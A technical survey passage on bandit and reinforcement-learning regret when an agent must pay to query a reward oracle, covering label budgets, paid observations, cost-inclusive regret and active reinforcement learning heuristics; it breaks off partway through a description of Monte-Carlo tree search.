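# Regret formulations that charge agents for reward-oracle queries

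## Regret when the agent must ask to see its reward

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, each of which gives a reward that the agent cannot predict exactly. A gambler faces this problem when trying to find out which of several slot machines pays best while already spending coins on them. The agent is usually scored by its regret, the reward it lost by not playing the best action in every round. Most bandit theory assumes that the agent sees the reward for its action in every round. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* lists this assumption as one of the framework's limitations. Without it, the agent has to decide in each round whether to ask a reward oracle, such as a human rater, for the reward. If asking has a cost and the score ignores it, the score will favour agents that ask in every round.

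A content moderation filter on a messaging service must pass or block each message immediately, before a person can review it, and the operator learns whether the decision was right only by paying someone to check. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and that of a chatbot, which must reply in real time although only a human assessor can tell how good the reply was. A search engine avoids this expense because its users' clicks provide feedback for free. Queries can also carry a non-monetary penalty, as when a recommendation system annoys its users by repeatedly asking for ratings.

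An early statement of the problem in AI safety is the section on scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, which is too long to spend on every training example. The paper proposes "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on all of them. In the version the paper describes as most interesting, the agent chooses when to see its reward and should use few feedback requests and little training time. An agent learning an Atari game might request the number of points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, but not request its reward on most other frames. The paper gives no formula for weighing requests against performance.

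"Scalable oversight" has since acquired a wider meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both the 2016 sense, making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 sense, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly separates the expense of frequent human evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. Regret formulations with a query charge address the expense. They assume that the oracle's answers are correct apart from random noise, and are used to study how many answers an agent needs.

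### The bandit, round by round

There are K actions and T rounds; T is the horizon. Action a has a mean reward μ_a, which the agent does not know. In each round t:

1. The agent plays an action.
2. The environment draws a reward for that action, and the reward goes into the agent's total.
3. The agent either queries the oracle and sees the reward (q_t = 1), or does not query and sees nothing (q_t = 0).

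The reward in step 2 accrues whether or not the agent looks at it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates this with a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. An unseen reward is therefore not a reward of zero. This problem also differs from that of sparse rewards, where, as *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out, the agent can observe every reward but few are informative.

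Write μ_max for the mean reward of the best action. The gap of action a is Δ_a = μ_max − μ_a, the average loss from playing a once instead of the best action. If regret_t stands for the gap of the action played in round t, then

plain regret = expected value of Σ regret_t,

with the sum running over all T rounds. Grouping the rounds by action gives an equivalent form, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use throughout their analysis: take each action's gap, multiply it by the expected number of times the agent plays that action, and add up. They call the quantity pseudo-regret, because the benchmark is the action with the best mean and not the action that happened to come out ahead in a particular run. Luck in a single run typically moves totals by something of the order of √T, which would swamp the finer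 differences between agents.

Suppose a chatbot has two styles of reply, with mean ratings of 0.7 and 0.5, and a horizon of 10,000 replies. It alternates between them for 400 rounds, asking for a rating each time, then commits to whichever style did better. It has played the worse style 200 times at a gap of 0.2, so its plain regret is 40, plus a negligible amount for the small chance that the 200 ratings of each style favor the worse one. It has also made 400 queries, which plain regret does not count.

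All this assumes stochastic rewards, meaning that each action has a fixed distribution and every draw is independent. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent may set each round's rewards to any values within a bounded range. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare this to a rigged casino. An action no longer has a fixed mean, so there are no gaps in the sense above, and the agent cannot expect to match the best sequence of actions in hindsight. The standard remedy is to use a weaker benchmark, the best single action played in every round. The agent will usually need to randomise, since an opponent who can predict its choices can set the rewards to make them do badly.

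### What it means for regret to grow like √T

Most bandit theorems concern how fast regret grows with the horizon T. An agent that never learns loses a constant amount per round, so its regret is proportional to T. If regret grows like √T, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles it, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret is exactly √T, the agent loses 100 units over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 units over a million rounds (0.001 per round).

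The square root comes from the hardest size of gap. To tell two actions apart, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations, where Δ is the gap between their mean rewards. If the gap is about 1/√T, the agent needs about T observations, as many as there are rounds. It may then play the worse action for a sizeable share of the rounds, losing about 1/√T each time and about √T in total. The agent would notice a much larger gap sooner, and a much smaller one would add little regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that for bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, every policy has worst-case regret of at least this order, and some policies achieve it.

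That bound is worst-case, so it holds however small the gaps are. An instance-dependent bound uses the gaps of the particular problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give one for an algorithm that always plays the action with the highest plausible mean. Its regret is at most a constant times ln T / Δ_a, summed over the inferior actions, plus a term that does not grow with T. For fixed gaps, this bound grows much more slowly than the square-root bound, but it becomes useless as a gap approaches zero. Both results assume that the agent sees every reward.

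### Adding states and transitions

Unlike in a bandit, an agent's actions in a Markov decision process (MDP) can affect its later options. At each step the agent is in some state, and its action affects both the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A good agent may therefore accept a poor reward now to reach a better state later. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. In the episodic version, each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, after which the agent starts again. Regret is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the agent's policy, summed over episodes.

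Hidden rewards fit easily into this setup. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent always sees which states it visits, since it has to act on them, and must query only for the rewards. The agent can therefore still learn something about how states change from a round without a query, whereas in the stochastic bandit above it learns nothing from such a round.

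### Three ways to charge for queries

With q_t as above, c for the price of a query and B for a limit on queries, researchers have scored the agent in the following ways:

- (a) Minimise the expected value of Σ (regret_t + c·q_t).
- (b) Minimise the expected value of Σ regret_t, subject to Σ q_t ≤ B.
- (c) Prove one bound on the expected value of Σ regret_t and another on the expected value of Σ q_t, for the same algorithm.

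Formulation (a) yields cost-inclusive regret. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; work first presented at a workshop in 2016) defines it for bandits, and Tucker and colleagues write it as plain regret plus c times the number of labels, where c is the charge per label. Someone has to choose c, in units of reward, before the score means anything. In the chatbot example, setting c to 0.1 makes ten ratings worth one full point of reply quality, and the agent's cost-inclusive regret is 40 + 0.1 × 400 = 80. If c were 1, it would be 440, with 400 of that coming from queries.

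In (b), Efroni and colleagues cap the number of queries instead of converting each one into a loss of reward. The budget B(t), which grows over time, is the total number of queries allowed up to round t. The agent may query only if it has not used up that total, so it can never exceed the budget, even on an unlucky run. The score does not penalize queries within the budget, and the agent gets no credit for leaving some unused.

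In *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) object to that feature of hard budgets and evaluate agents by both regret and the expected number of queries. This is formulation (c), and a guarantee on both metrics is a joint bound. This formulation comes closest to the 2016 wish for an agent economical in two things at once. Its drawback is that when one agent has less regret and another makes fewer queries, we can't rank them without deciding how much regret a query is worth.

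### The agent that never needs to ask

All three formulations measure regret against a comparator that is given the best action at the start, plays it T times, and makes no queries. Krueger and colleagues describe cost-inclusive regret as the reward lost because the learner did not "blindly choose the best option in every round". *Beyond Optimism* gives a small example of this in an MDP where the agent can press a button that makes rewards visible at a cost. The optimal policy goes straight to the rewarding cell without pressing the button.

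Under (a), every query counts as loss, including the ones the agent needed to find the best action. An agent that plays the best action and queries in every round has zero plain regret, but its cost-inclusive regret is cT, which grows as fast as that of an agent that learns nothing. Merlis and colleagues point out more generally that unnecessary querying produces regret linear in T at any fixed query cost, however small. An agent's cost-inclusive regret can grow more slowly than T only if the agent queries in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

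Charging the comparator for its information, which might seem fairer, would not change the order of the agents on any one problem, because the comparator's total is the same constant for all of them. It would change how small a regret has to be to count as good. If the comparator paid c in every round, every agent's regret would fall by cT, a competent agent that stopped asking early would have negative regret, and statements about growth rates would lose most of their content. Even against the all-knowing comparator, an agent that never asks and happens to guess the best action has zero regret. Guarantees therefore have to cover a whole class of problems, since no single guess is right on all of them.

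In (b) and (c) the comparator matters less for queries. It satisfies any budget trivially, and the agent's regret contains only lost reward.

### What the agent may ask about

So far the oracle has revealed only the reward of the action just taken. The agent must therefore play an action to learn about it, and querying a bad action adds both the gap and the query charge to its regret. Krueger and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that a human judging the agent may notice features of the situation that are missing from the agent's description of it, in which case the human can judge only what is actually happening. If the description captured everything important, the agent could also ask about past or hypothetical actions.

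Other oracles let the agent query the reward of any action, played or not. In bandits with paid observations, a setting that *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) traces to Seldin and colleagues, the agent plays one action and separately chooses which actions to observe. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the agent pays c for each action it observes and can make anywhere from zero to K queries in a round. An agent with this kind of access can keep playing the action it believes is best while it buys information about the others, so exploring adds query fees but doesn't require giving up reward.

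An oracle may also report which of two actions is better, but not by how much, or it may act as a mentor and name the right action. The joint bounds of 2023 to 2026 mostly concern these two kinds of oracle. Krueger and colleagues note another variant in TAMER, a framework for training agents with live human feedback, where the human typically signals an action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward.

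Queries to different oracles can't be compared by count alone. In the simplest learning problem, an agent must decide whether an unknown action is better or worse than one whose mean reward it already knows. Tucker and colleagues show that this takes at most 8·log(2T/δ)/Δ² reward queries, where Δ is the gap between the two means and δ is the permitted chance of error. Shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 raises that limit a hundredfold, while a mentor who knows the answer can give it in one query at either gap. But working out the right action may take a person far longer than rating an action already taken, and for some tasks nobody can do it. To tell whether an algorithm that makes 50 mentor queries requires less work than one that makes 5,000 reward queries, we also need to know how much work each kind of answer takes.

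## Label budgets and paid observations in adversarial prediction, 2005 to 2014

Researchers first studied query budgets in prediction with expert advice, where a forecaster guesses the next element of a sequence, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, after hearing the guesses of K experts. Choosing which expert to follow corresponds to choosing an action in a bandit. An opponent may pick the sequence, so regret is measured against the best single expert in hindsight. In 1997, Helmbold and Panizza proposed a variant in which the forecaster learns the true outcome, or label, only if it asks. In *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) found how fast regret must grow when the number of requests has a fixed limit.

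One label provides more information than one reward query does in a bandit problem. For example, a forecaster that learns it rained can score all K experts, including those it ignored.

### Asking by coin flip

Write m for the number of labels the agent may request over T rounds. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, give a version of the algorithm with explicit constants, for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent keeps an estimated total reward for each action, starting at zero. In each round it does the following:

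1. It plays an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × the action's estimated total). The learning rate η is a number that the designer sets in advance.
2. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability ε = m/T, and requests the label only on heads.
3. On heads, it divides each action's reward by ε and adds the result to that action's estimated total. On tails, it changes nothing.

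With 400 labels over 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.04. A reward of 0.7 adds 17.5 to the total if the agent looks, which happens in one round out of 25 on average, and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.7. This works for any rewards the opponent picks, provided the opponent cannot predict the coin flips. If the agent instead looked in every 25th round, an opponent who knew the schedule could give a bad action high rewards in exactly those rounds.

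The estimates are right on average, but they move in large jumps, and the learning rate has to allow for that. Audibert and Bubeck's proof bounds plain regret by

(ln K)/η + ηT/(8ε).

The first term is large when η is small, because the agent is then slow to abandon bad actions. The second term is large when η is large, because the agent then overreacts to the inflated rewards, and a smaller ε inflates them more. Setting η = √(8m ln K)/T makes the two terms equal and gives

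plain regret ≤ T·√(ln K/(2m)).

For two actions, 10,000 rounds and 400 labels, the regret bound is 294, compared with 59 when every round is labeled. Cutting the labels by a factor of 25 therefore multiplies the bound by five, the square root of 25. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches this rate, so no other way of choosing when to request labels can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor.

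The conference version, by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), also covers a weaker goal called Hannan consistency, which requires the average regret per round to vanish over time. They achieve it with a number of labels that grows only slightly faster than ln T. The formula above concerns an average over runs, and for that average any growing m is enough, since √(ln K/(2m)) shrinks as m grows. Hannan consistency needs more labels because it has to hold with probability one in a single endless run. Audibert and Bubeck's bound for single runs, which may fail with probability δ, contains ln(2K/δ) in place of ln K. To make failures rare enough over an endless run, δ has to shrink roughly like a power of 1/T, so ln(1/δ) grows like ln T and m has to grow faster than that. With so few labels, the total regret still grows only slightly slower than T.

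An agent that requests each label with probability m/T makes m requests only on average. In the example, it would make more than 400 in nearly half of all runs. To keep every run within the limit, Audibert and Bubeck lower the probability to 3m/(4T) and allow no requests after the first m. The agent then makes about 300 requests, with a standard deviation of 17, and almost never reaches the limit. Their bound for this version is T·√(27 ln(6K)/m), which is 4,095 in the example. It grows at the same rate as the earlier bound but is 14 times as large, partly because it covers a stricter quantity: the expected regret against whichever action performed best in each run, even when the opponent reacts to the agent's past choices.

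The coin flip does not depend on anything the agent has learned, and later papers improved on this for easier sequences. The label-efficient bandit algorithm in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) guesses each loss and scales up only the error in that guess, so its estimates vary less when losses change slowly. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) varies the probability of requesting a label. Its forecaster for binary sequences keeps the optimal worst-case regret guarantee and requests far fewer labels in benign settings.

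### Seeing only the action just played

Audibert and Bubeck credit György and Ottucsák (2006) with the bandit version, in which a query reveals only the reward of the action just played. This is the reward oracle described earlier, with an opponent setting the rewards. The agent can now miss an action's reward because it played another action or because it didn't query. It corrects for both by dividing the observed reward by ε times the probability of playing that action. If that probability is 0.1 and ε is 0.04, it multiplies the reward by 250.

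When each query gives feedback on only one action, the best achievable regret is of order T√(K/m), compared with T√(ln K/m) when one label gives feedback on every action. With 100 actions, K is about 22 times ln K, so the bandit agent needs about 22 times as many queries for the same regret, ignoring constants.

The rate comes from the same argument as the √T rate for ordinary bandits. An agent that spreads m queries evenly over K actions observes each one m/K times, so it cannot detect gaps smaller than about √(K/m) and can lose about that much per round.

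Earlier upper bounds had an extra factor of √(ln K). Audibert and Bubeck removed it by using a power function instead of the exponential to turn estimated totals into probabilities, and they proved the first lower bound for this game. Together these results settle the growth rate for the version in which the agent may make m queries on average. The new upper bound is less useful as a numerical guarantee. It is 8T√(K/m), while the bound for the exponential version is T√(3.2·K ln K/m), which is smaller unless there are more than about 485 million actions (ln K > 20). For two actions, 10,000 rounds and 400 queries, the new bound is 5,657 and the exponential version's is 1,053.

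A more informative answer to each query can also slow the growth of regret. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query also reveals the best action, and regret is at most twice the smaller of T√(2 ln K/m) and T² ln K/m². Ignoring logarithms, the second expression is smaller once the number of queries, m, exceeds about T^(2/3). With T^(3/4) queries, the bound grows like T^(1/2) instead of T^(5/8).

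### Paying for each observation

A formulation can charge for queries instead of limiting their number. Zolghadr, Bartók and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that recommends treatments in *Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels* (2013). The tool can order tests at known costs before making a recommendation, and can later pay to follow up the patient and learn whether the treatment worked. Its total loss is its prediction losses plus all these payments. Regret is the difference between this total and that of the best fixed predictor, which pays for the tests it uses but not for any follow-up.

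In this model, Zolghadr and colleagues find that worst-case regret grows like √T if follow-up is free, however much the tests cost. If follow-up has a positive price, regret grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They attribute the increase to the comparator, which pays for tests but never for follow-up to see an outcome. Test costs therefore add no regret for an agent that uses the same tests as the comparator.

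A year later, *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues, 2014) extended priced observations to adversarial bandits. The first of its two problems has a limit on observations instead of a price. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (2013) motivates this problem with financial advisers who design portfolios and charge for their advice. An investor who can't afford to consult all N advisers consults M in each round. Seldin and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √((N/M)·T ln N), which equals T√(N ln N/m) when written in terms of the total number of consultations, m = MT. This matches the label-efficient bandit rate with its original logarithmic factor, with experts in place of actions. In both the label-efficient and limited-advice problems, the bound depends on the total number of observations, whether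 the agent makes a few in every round or one in an occasional round.

Their second problem is the multi-armed bandit with paid observations, in which the agent may buy the reward of any action, played or not, at a price c each. With O_t for the set of actions observed in round t, the score is the expected value of

Σ (loss of the action played − loss of the best single action + c × number of actions in O_t).

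In each round, an algorithm for this problem has to choose at random which action to play and which actions to observe. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) extend the model in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* and use separate probabilities for the two choices. The probabilities for playing should favour actions that look good, while those for observing have to balance the noise in the estimates against the fees. The agent can therefore regularly observe an action that it hardly ever plays.

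Seldin and colleagues' algorithm has cost-inclusive regret of order

(cK ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T ln K)

in the worst case. Their lower bounds show that nothing in this expression can improve except the logarithmic factors. They also treat prices that differ between actions and change over time.

### From a budget to a price

The exponent 2/3 follows from the budget bound by a short calculation. An agent with a budget of m queries has plain regret of order T√(K/m) and pays cm in fees. If it may choose its own budget, it should minimise

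T√(K/m) + cm.

The derivative with respect to m is −(T√K)/(2m^(3/2)) + c. Setting it to zero gives m = (T√K/2c)^(2/3), where the regret term equals exactly 2cm. At the best budget, then, the agent loses twice as much through poor actions as it pays in fees, and the total is 3cm, or

3·2^(−2/3)·(cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) ≈ 1.89·(cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For 10,000 rounds, two actions and a price of 1, with the constants in the budget bound dropped, the calculation gives:

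| Queries (m) | Plain regret | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,414 | 100 | 1,514 |
| 368 | 737 | 368 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 447 | 1,000 | 1,447 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10,000 | 10,141 |

The best budget is about 368 queries, or one round in 27. Querying in every round gives the lowest plain regret, but the total is nine times as high as with the best budget. The total changes little near the minimum. Half as many queries would raise it by 11 per cent, and twice as many by 14 per cent. If the game lasted eight times as long, the best budget and the total would both be four times as large, so the agent would query in half the proportion of rounds.

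The same calculation recovers the 2014 bound. With the logarithm included, the budget bound is T√(K ln K/m), and minimising the sum of this bound and the total price cm over m gives (cK ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) up to a constant. The other term in the 2014 bound, √(T ln K), covers very low prices, where the number of observations reaches its maximum of KT, one of each action in each round. Setting m = KT in the budget bound gives √(T ln K), which is the only term that remains when observations are free.

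A lower bound for a query budget also gives a rough lower bound for a price per query. Suppose an agent's cost-inclusive regret is at most R on every problem with fixed mean rewards. Plain regret cannot be negative on such problems, so the agent makes at most R/c queries on average. The budget lower bound then implies that its plain regret is about T√(cK/R) on some problem, and R must be at least that large. Solving for R gives (cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) again. In the worst case, a budget and a price therefore describe nearly the same problem.

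### Why the exponent rises from 1/2 to 2/3

When feedback is free, each observation of an inferior action adds only Δ, the gap between its expected reward and the best action's, to the agent's regret, and the hardest gap is about 1/√T. When each observation has a price c, the agent also pays c for each of the roughly 1/Δ² observations needed to detect the gap, however small it is. Detecting the gap then adds about c/Δ² to the regret, while never detecting it adds up to ΔT. These amounts are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then c^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

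The hardest gap is therefore larger, rising from 0.01 to about 0.046 with 10,000 rounds and a price of 1 per query. An agent facing a gap of 0.01 would have to spend about 10,000 on queries to avoid a loss of at most 100, so it does better to leave the gap undetected.

This reasoning treats the price c as fixed while T grows. If the price is low enough, below about 0.007 in the two-action example, the agent can ask in every round as before. If c falls in proportion to 1/√T, the fees for asking in every round are of order √T, and total regret grows at the same rate as before.

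*A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* places paid observations among problems with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), along with bandits in which the agent pays to switch actions. It also cites a classification of partial monitoring, a general framework for games with limited feedback, into games whose worst-case regret is zero, of order √T, of order T^(2/3), or at least proportional to T.

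An agent that follows the budget calculation queries the reward oracle as often in its last thousand rounds as in its first thousand. This is sensible against an opponent, because an action that has done badly so far may start doing well. If each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, an agent that has found the best action gains nothing from further queries, and the 2024 algorithm's regret, including query fees, then grows only as ln T.

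## Active reinforcement learning puts a price on each reward, 2016 to 2018

When each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, an agent that pays for queries has to decide when it has learned enough to stop querying. Krueger and colleagues called this problem active reinforcement learning, by analogy with active learning, in which a classifier chooses which examples a person should label. Unlike the classifier, which has to predict labels, the agent has to maximize its total reward after fees, so a query is worth its fee only if the answer might change what the agent does.

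In their bandit version, the agent knows the horizon T and the price c, which is the same for every action and round, and it minimises cost-inclusive regret. The best plan is to query for some number of rounds and then commit to one action. An agent that skips a query enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so a query that wasn't worth making in one round isn't worth making in the next. A later proof also supports putting the queries first. The remaining problem is to decide when to stop querying.

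### Between two familiar problems

Krueger and colleagues treat the active bandit as a partial monitoring game with 2K actions, since the agent can take each of the K original actions with or without a query. A query adds a cost of c and reveals the reward. Without one, the agent sees a blank. Partial monitoring games are classified by how fast regret grows with the number of steps T. Ordinary bandits are "easy" (√T), while active bandits are "hard" (T^(2/3)) because a query costs the same however small the gap between the actions' expected rewards is.

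An algorithm can achieve the T^(2/3) rate while ignoring the query price c, since a constant factor doesn't affect a growth rate. But the price matters in practice, because by the budget calculation in the previous section, raising c from 2 to 50 should cut the number of queries by a factor of about 8.5. Krueger and colleagues therefore wanted a rule that responds to c and still works at both extremes.

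When the query cost c is 0, the problem is an ordinary bandit. When c is much larger than any gap between the actions' expected rewards, the problem becomes best-arm identification, where an agent gathers information first and is scored only on the action it finally picks. For example, if c is 50 and the gap is 0.2, querying the worse action raises the cost of that round from 50 to 50.2, so the agent may as well query whichever action is most informative. If c is higher still, the agent may do best to make no queries and choose an action based on its prior beliefs.

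A rule that is good at one extreme tends to be poor at the other. An agent with very low regret in an ordinary bandit rarely plays the actions that look inferior, so it has few observations to check whether they are. Krueger and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz showing that low regret during learning puts a lower limit on the expected gap of the action the agent finally recommends.

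### Why the usual exploration rules never ask

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning they play the action with the highest plausible mean. In an active bandit, an optimistic agent can play an action with or without a query. The reward is the same either way, but querying adds the query cost c, so the agent never queries. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. The agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real, so it expects to learn nothing from a query. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, add the case of an agent that learns the value of each option by trial and error and explores at random. It correctly learns that querying is always worse than taking the same action without a query, so it learns not to query.

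*Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor where pressing a button makes rewards visible but incurs a penalty. There is a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. An optimistic agent that has seen neither reward rates both coins equally highly and walks to the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees no reward there, so it doesn't lower its estimate, and it repeats this in every later episode.

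Some rules assign a value to information but still can't be used to decide when to query the reward. An index rule scores each action separately and picks the one with the highest score, but the value of learning about one action depends on the others. Paying to observe an action whose mean lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can make sense if the alternative is a sure 0.5, but is pointless if it is a sure 0.9.

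A natural remedy is to compare c with the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the agent's later choices. But a single answer rarely changes those choices. Suppose one action has succeeded 7 times out of 10 and another 5 times out of 10. One more observation can raise the second only to 6 out of 11 or lower the first to 7 out of 11, so the first stays ahead. The next query therefore has a value of exactly zero by this measure. An agent that looks only one query ahead stops querying too early, because the second action still has about one chance in five of being better.

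When rewards are 0 or 1, dynamic programming over every possible record of successes and failures can in principle find the best policy, but with K actions and T rounds the number of records grows like T^(2K). For 10,000 rounds, that is 10^16 records with two actions and 10^48 with six.

### What would it cost to change the agent's mind?

Krueger and colleagues' own rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates the price of a whole run of queries. Let m̂ be the estimated number of queries in a row that it would take for another action to catch up with the current leader. Let R̂ be the expected regret of committing to the leader now, according to the agent's beliefs. The agent queries only if

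c·m̂ < α·R̂,

where α is a positive number that the designer tunes. Otherwise it commits. They estimate m̂ as

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2·min ((n_i + 1)·Δ̂_i)²⌉},

where n_i is the number of observations of action i, Δ̂_i is its estimated gap, the brackets mean rounding up, and the minimum runs over the leader's rivals. The square makes sense if one thinks of the successes as a random walk. To catch up, a rival's total has to gain about (n_i + 1)·Δ̂_i relative to expectation, and a random walk typically takes about d² steps to move a distance d.

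Take two actions with rewards of 0 or 1, a horizon of 10,000, a price of 2 and α = 1, and suppose that the estimated gap stays at 0.2. A normal approximation for R̂ gives:

| Observations of each action | Queries to change the leader (m̂) | Their price (c·m̂) | Expected regret of committing (R̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 16 | 259 |
| 20 | 36 | 72 | 77 |
| 21 | 39 | 78 | 70 |
| 40 | 135 | 270 | 16 |

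The agent commits after 21 observations of each action, having paid 84 in fees. As evidence accumulates, the leader becomes harder to overturn and less likely to be wrong, so the two sides of the inequality move in opposite directions. R̂ is also the value of knowing every mean exactly, so no finite number of queries can be worth more. The rule therefore compares a rough estimate of the fees needed to change the agent's choice with the most that a change could save.

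Krueger and colleagues tested the mind-changing heuristic on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, a horizon of 10,000 and query prices of 2 and 50. All the agents chose their actions with an existing bandit algorithm, DMED, but differed in how they decided when to query. Two of the heuristic's rivals ignored the price. One queried in round t with probability 1/t, which comes to about ten queries over the horizon, or about 20 in fees at the lower price and 490 at the higher one. The other stopped querying once DMED had narrowed the options to a single action. A third rival estimated the value of several queries in a row, using normal distributions to keep the calculation manageable. The heuristic never quite beat the best of its rivals, but its performance suffered less when the price changed.

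They ran a further test at a price of 2 per query with six actions, one with a mean reward of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. Committing to the second-best action from the start would lose 2,000, the price of 1,000 queries, while querying in every round would cost 20,000. They compared the heuristic with a version of DMED that stopped querying at a time fixed in advance. The heuristic had slightly lower mean regret, and its results were much less sensitive to the choice of α than DMED's were to the stopping time. This is useful in practice because the right stopping time depends on gaps between the means that the agent doesn't know, but one six-action problem is not much evidence for the advantage.

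### States that are not worth a query

In an MDP, the agent also has to decide which states to query. Krueger and colleagues' "long-Y" environment is a corridor that splits into two branches at the far end. The agent walks the whole corridor under every policy, so the rewards there add the same amount to every policy's return and don't affect which end state is the better choice. The agent should therefore query only the two end states. The starting position in chess isn't worth querying either, since every game passes through it exactly once.

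An agent trying to learn the reward function accurately would query the corridor too. But not knowing a reward increases cost-inclusive regret only if it leads to a worse decision.

Since an agent can learn how states change without querying rewards, the best agent in some environments spends its first rounds learning the transitions and makes no queries until it knows which states its choices can affect. In a bandit, by contrast, an agent has reason to try an apparently inferior action only if it also queries the reward.

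Krueger and colleagues built their MDP algorithms on posterior sampling, the MDP version of Thompson sampling, and added separate rules for querying. The simplest rule is to query each state-action pair the first N times it occurs. The agent chooses N through "simulated query rollouts". It draws possible environments from its beliefs, simulates its own performance in them over all the episodes for each candidate N, and keeps the N with the best result after subtracting query costs. Since every candidate needs its own simulations, the method can compare only a small set of strategies. A faster approximation assumes that the simulated agent learns the rewards directly, without traveling to the states. The agent can run it at the start of each episode to adjust N to the time remaining.

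A single N for the whole environment still wastes queries on the corridor. The alternative is to estimate the value of information for each pair (s, a) by comparing two agents:

VOI(s, a) = expected value of (return of the informed agent − return of the ignorant agent),

where the expectation runs over the environments that the agent considers possible. In the "greedy" version, the ignorant agent has the current beliefs and the informed one also knows the reward of (s, a). In the "omniscient" version, the informed agent knows every reward and the ignorant one knows all of them except that of (s, a). For a corridor state both versions give zero, as the two agents behave identically. The number of queries is then

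N(s, a) = k·E·VOI(s, a)/c,

where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to query. If knowing a reward is worth 0.05 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain and k is 1, the agent makes about 205 queries at a price of 1 and about 20 at a price of 10.

Multiplying both sides by c shows a weakness in the rule. The fees for a pair equal k times the total expected benefit of knowing its reward, so at k = 1 they use up the entire benefit unless the estimated value falls as answers come in. The formula also uses the value of perfect information, although a query gives only one noisy sample, and it omits the reward the agent gives up to reach a state it visits only to query.

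Krueger and colleagues compared these rules over 4,096 episodes at query prices of 1 and 10. Besides the long-Y environment, they used a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, and a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal. The agent knew the transitions and started with a standard normal belief about each reward. The baselines could make up to 25 queries per state-action pair, with the limit applied either to each pair separately or as a pooled total. They chose 25 based on earlier experiments, which a designer facing a new task would not have.

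The value-of-information rules did better in the long-Y environment because they did not query in the corridor. Simulated rollouts did better in the chain, and the grid results were similar. There the value-of-information agents collected higher returns, but their extra queries cost more than they gained, as the arithmetic above suggests for k = 1, the setting used. They also queried relatively little in the early episodes, when the answers would have stayed useful longest. Each estimate relied on a single sampled environment, and in many such samples even a reward worth knowing makes no difference. At the higher price, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic initial beliefs, and they caution against reading the results as a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms.

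### Searching through possible futures

Schulze and Evans describe a hypothetical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. The example motivates a method that plans its queries instead of following a rule of thumb.

They treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which a query moves the agent from one set of beliefs to another, and the benefit of the answer appears as higher reward later on. The best policy in this larger problem is automatically the best way to query, but it has far too many states to solve exactly. Monte-Carlo tree search samples possible futures instead. Before each real step, the agent repeats the following many times:

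1. It draws one possible environment from its current beliefs.
2. It simulates a run through a tree of possible histories, choosing at each point what to do and whether to query. It favours options that have done well or that it has seldom tried. A simulated query costs c, and the tree branches according to the reward it reveals.
3. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with a fast, simple policy that makes no queries.
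4. It adds the run's total, after fees, to the average for each option it chose.

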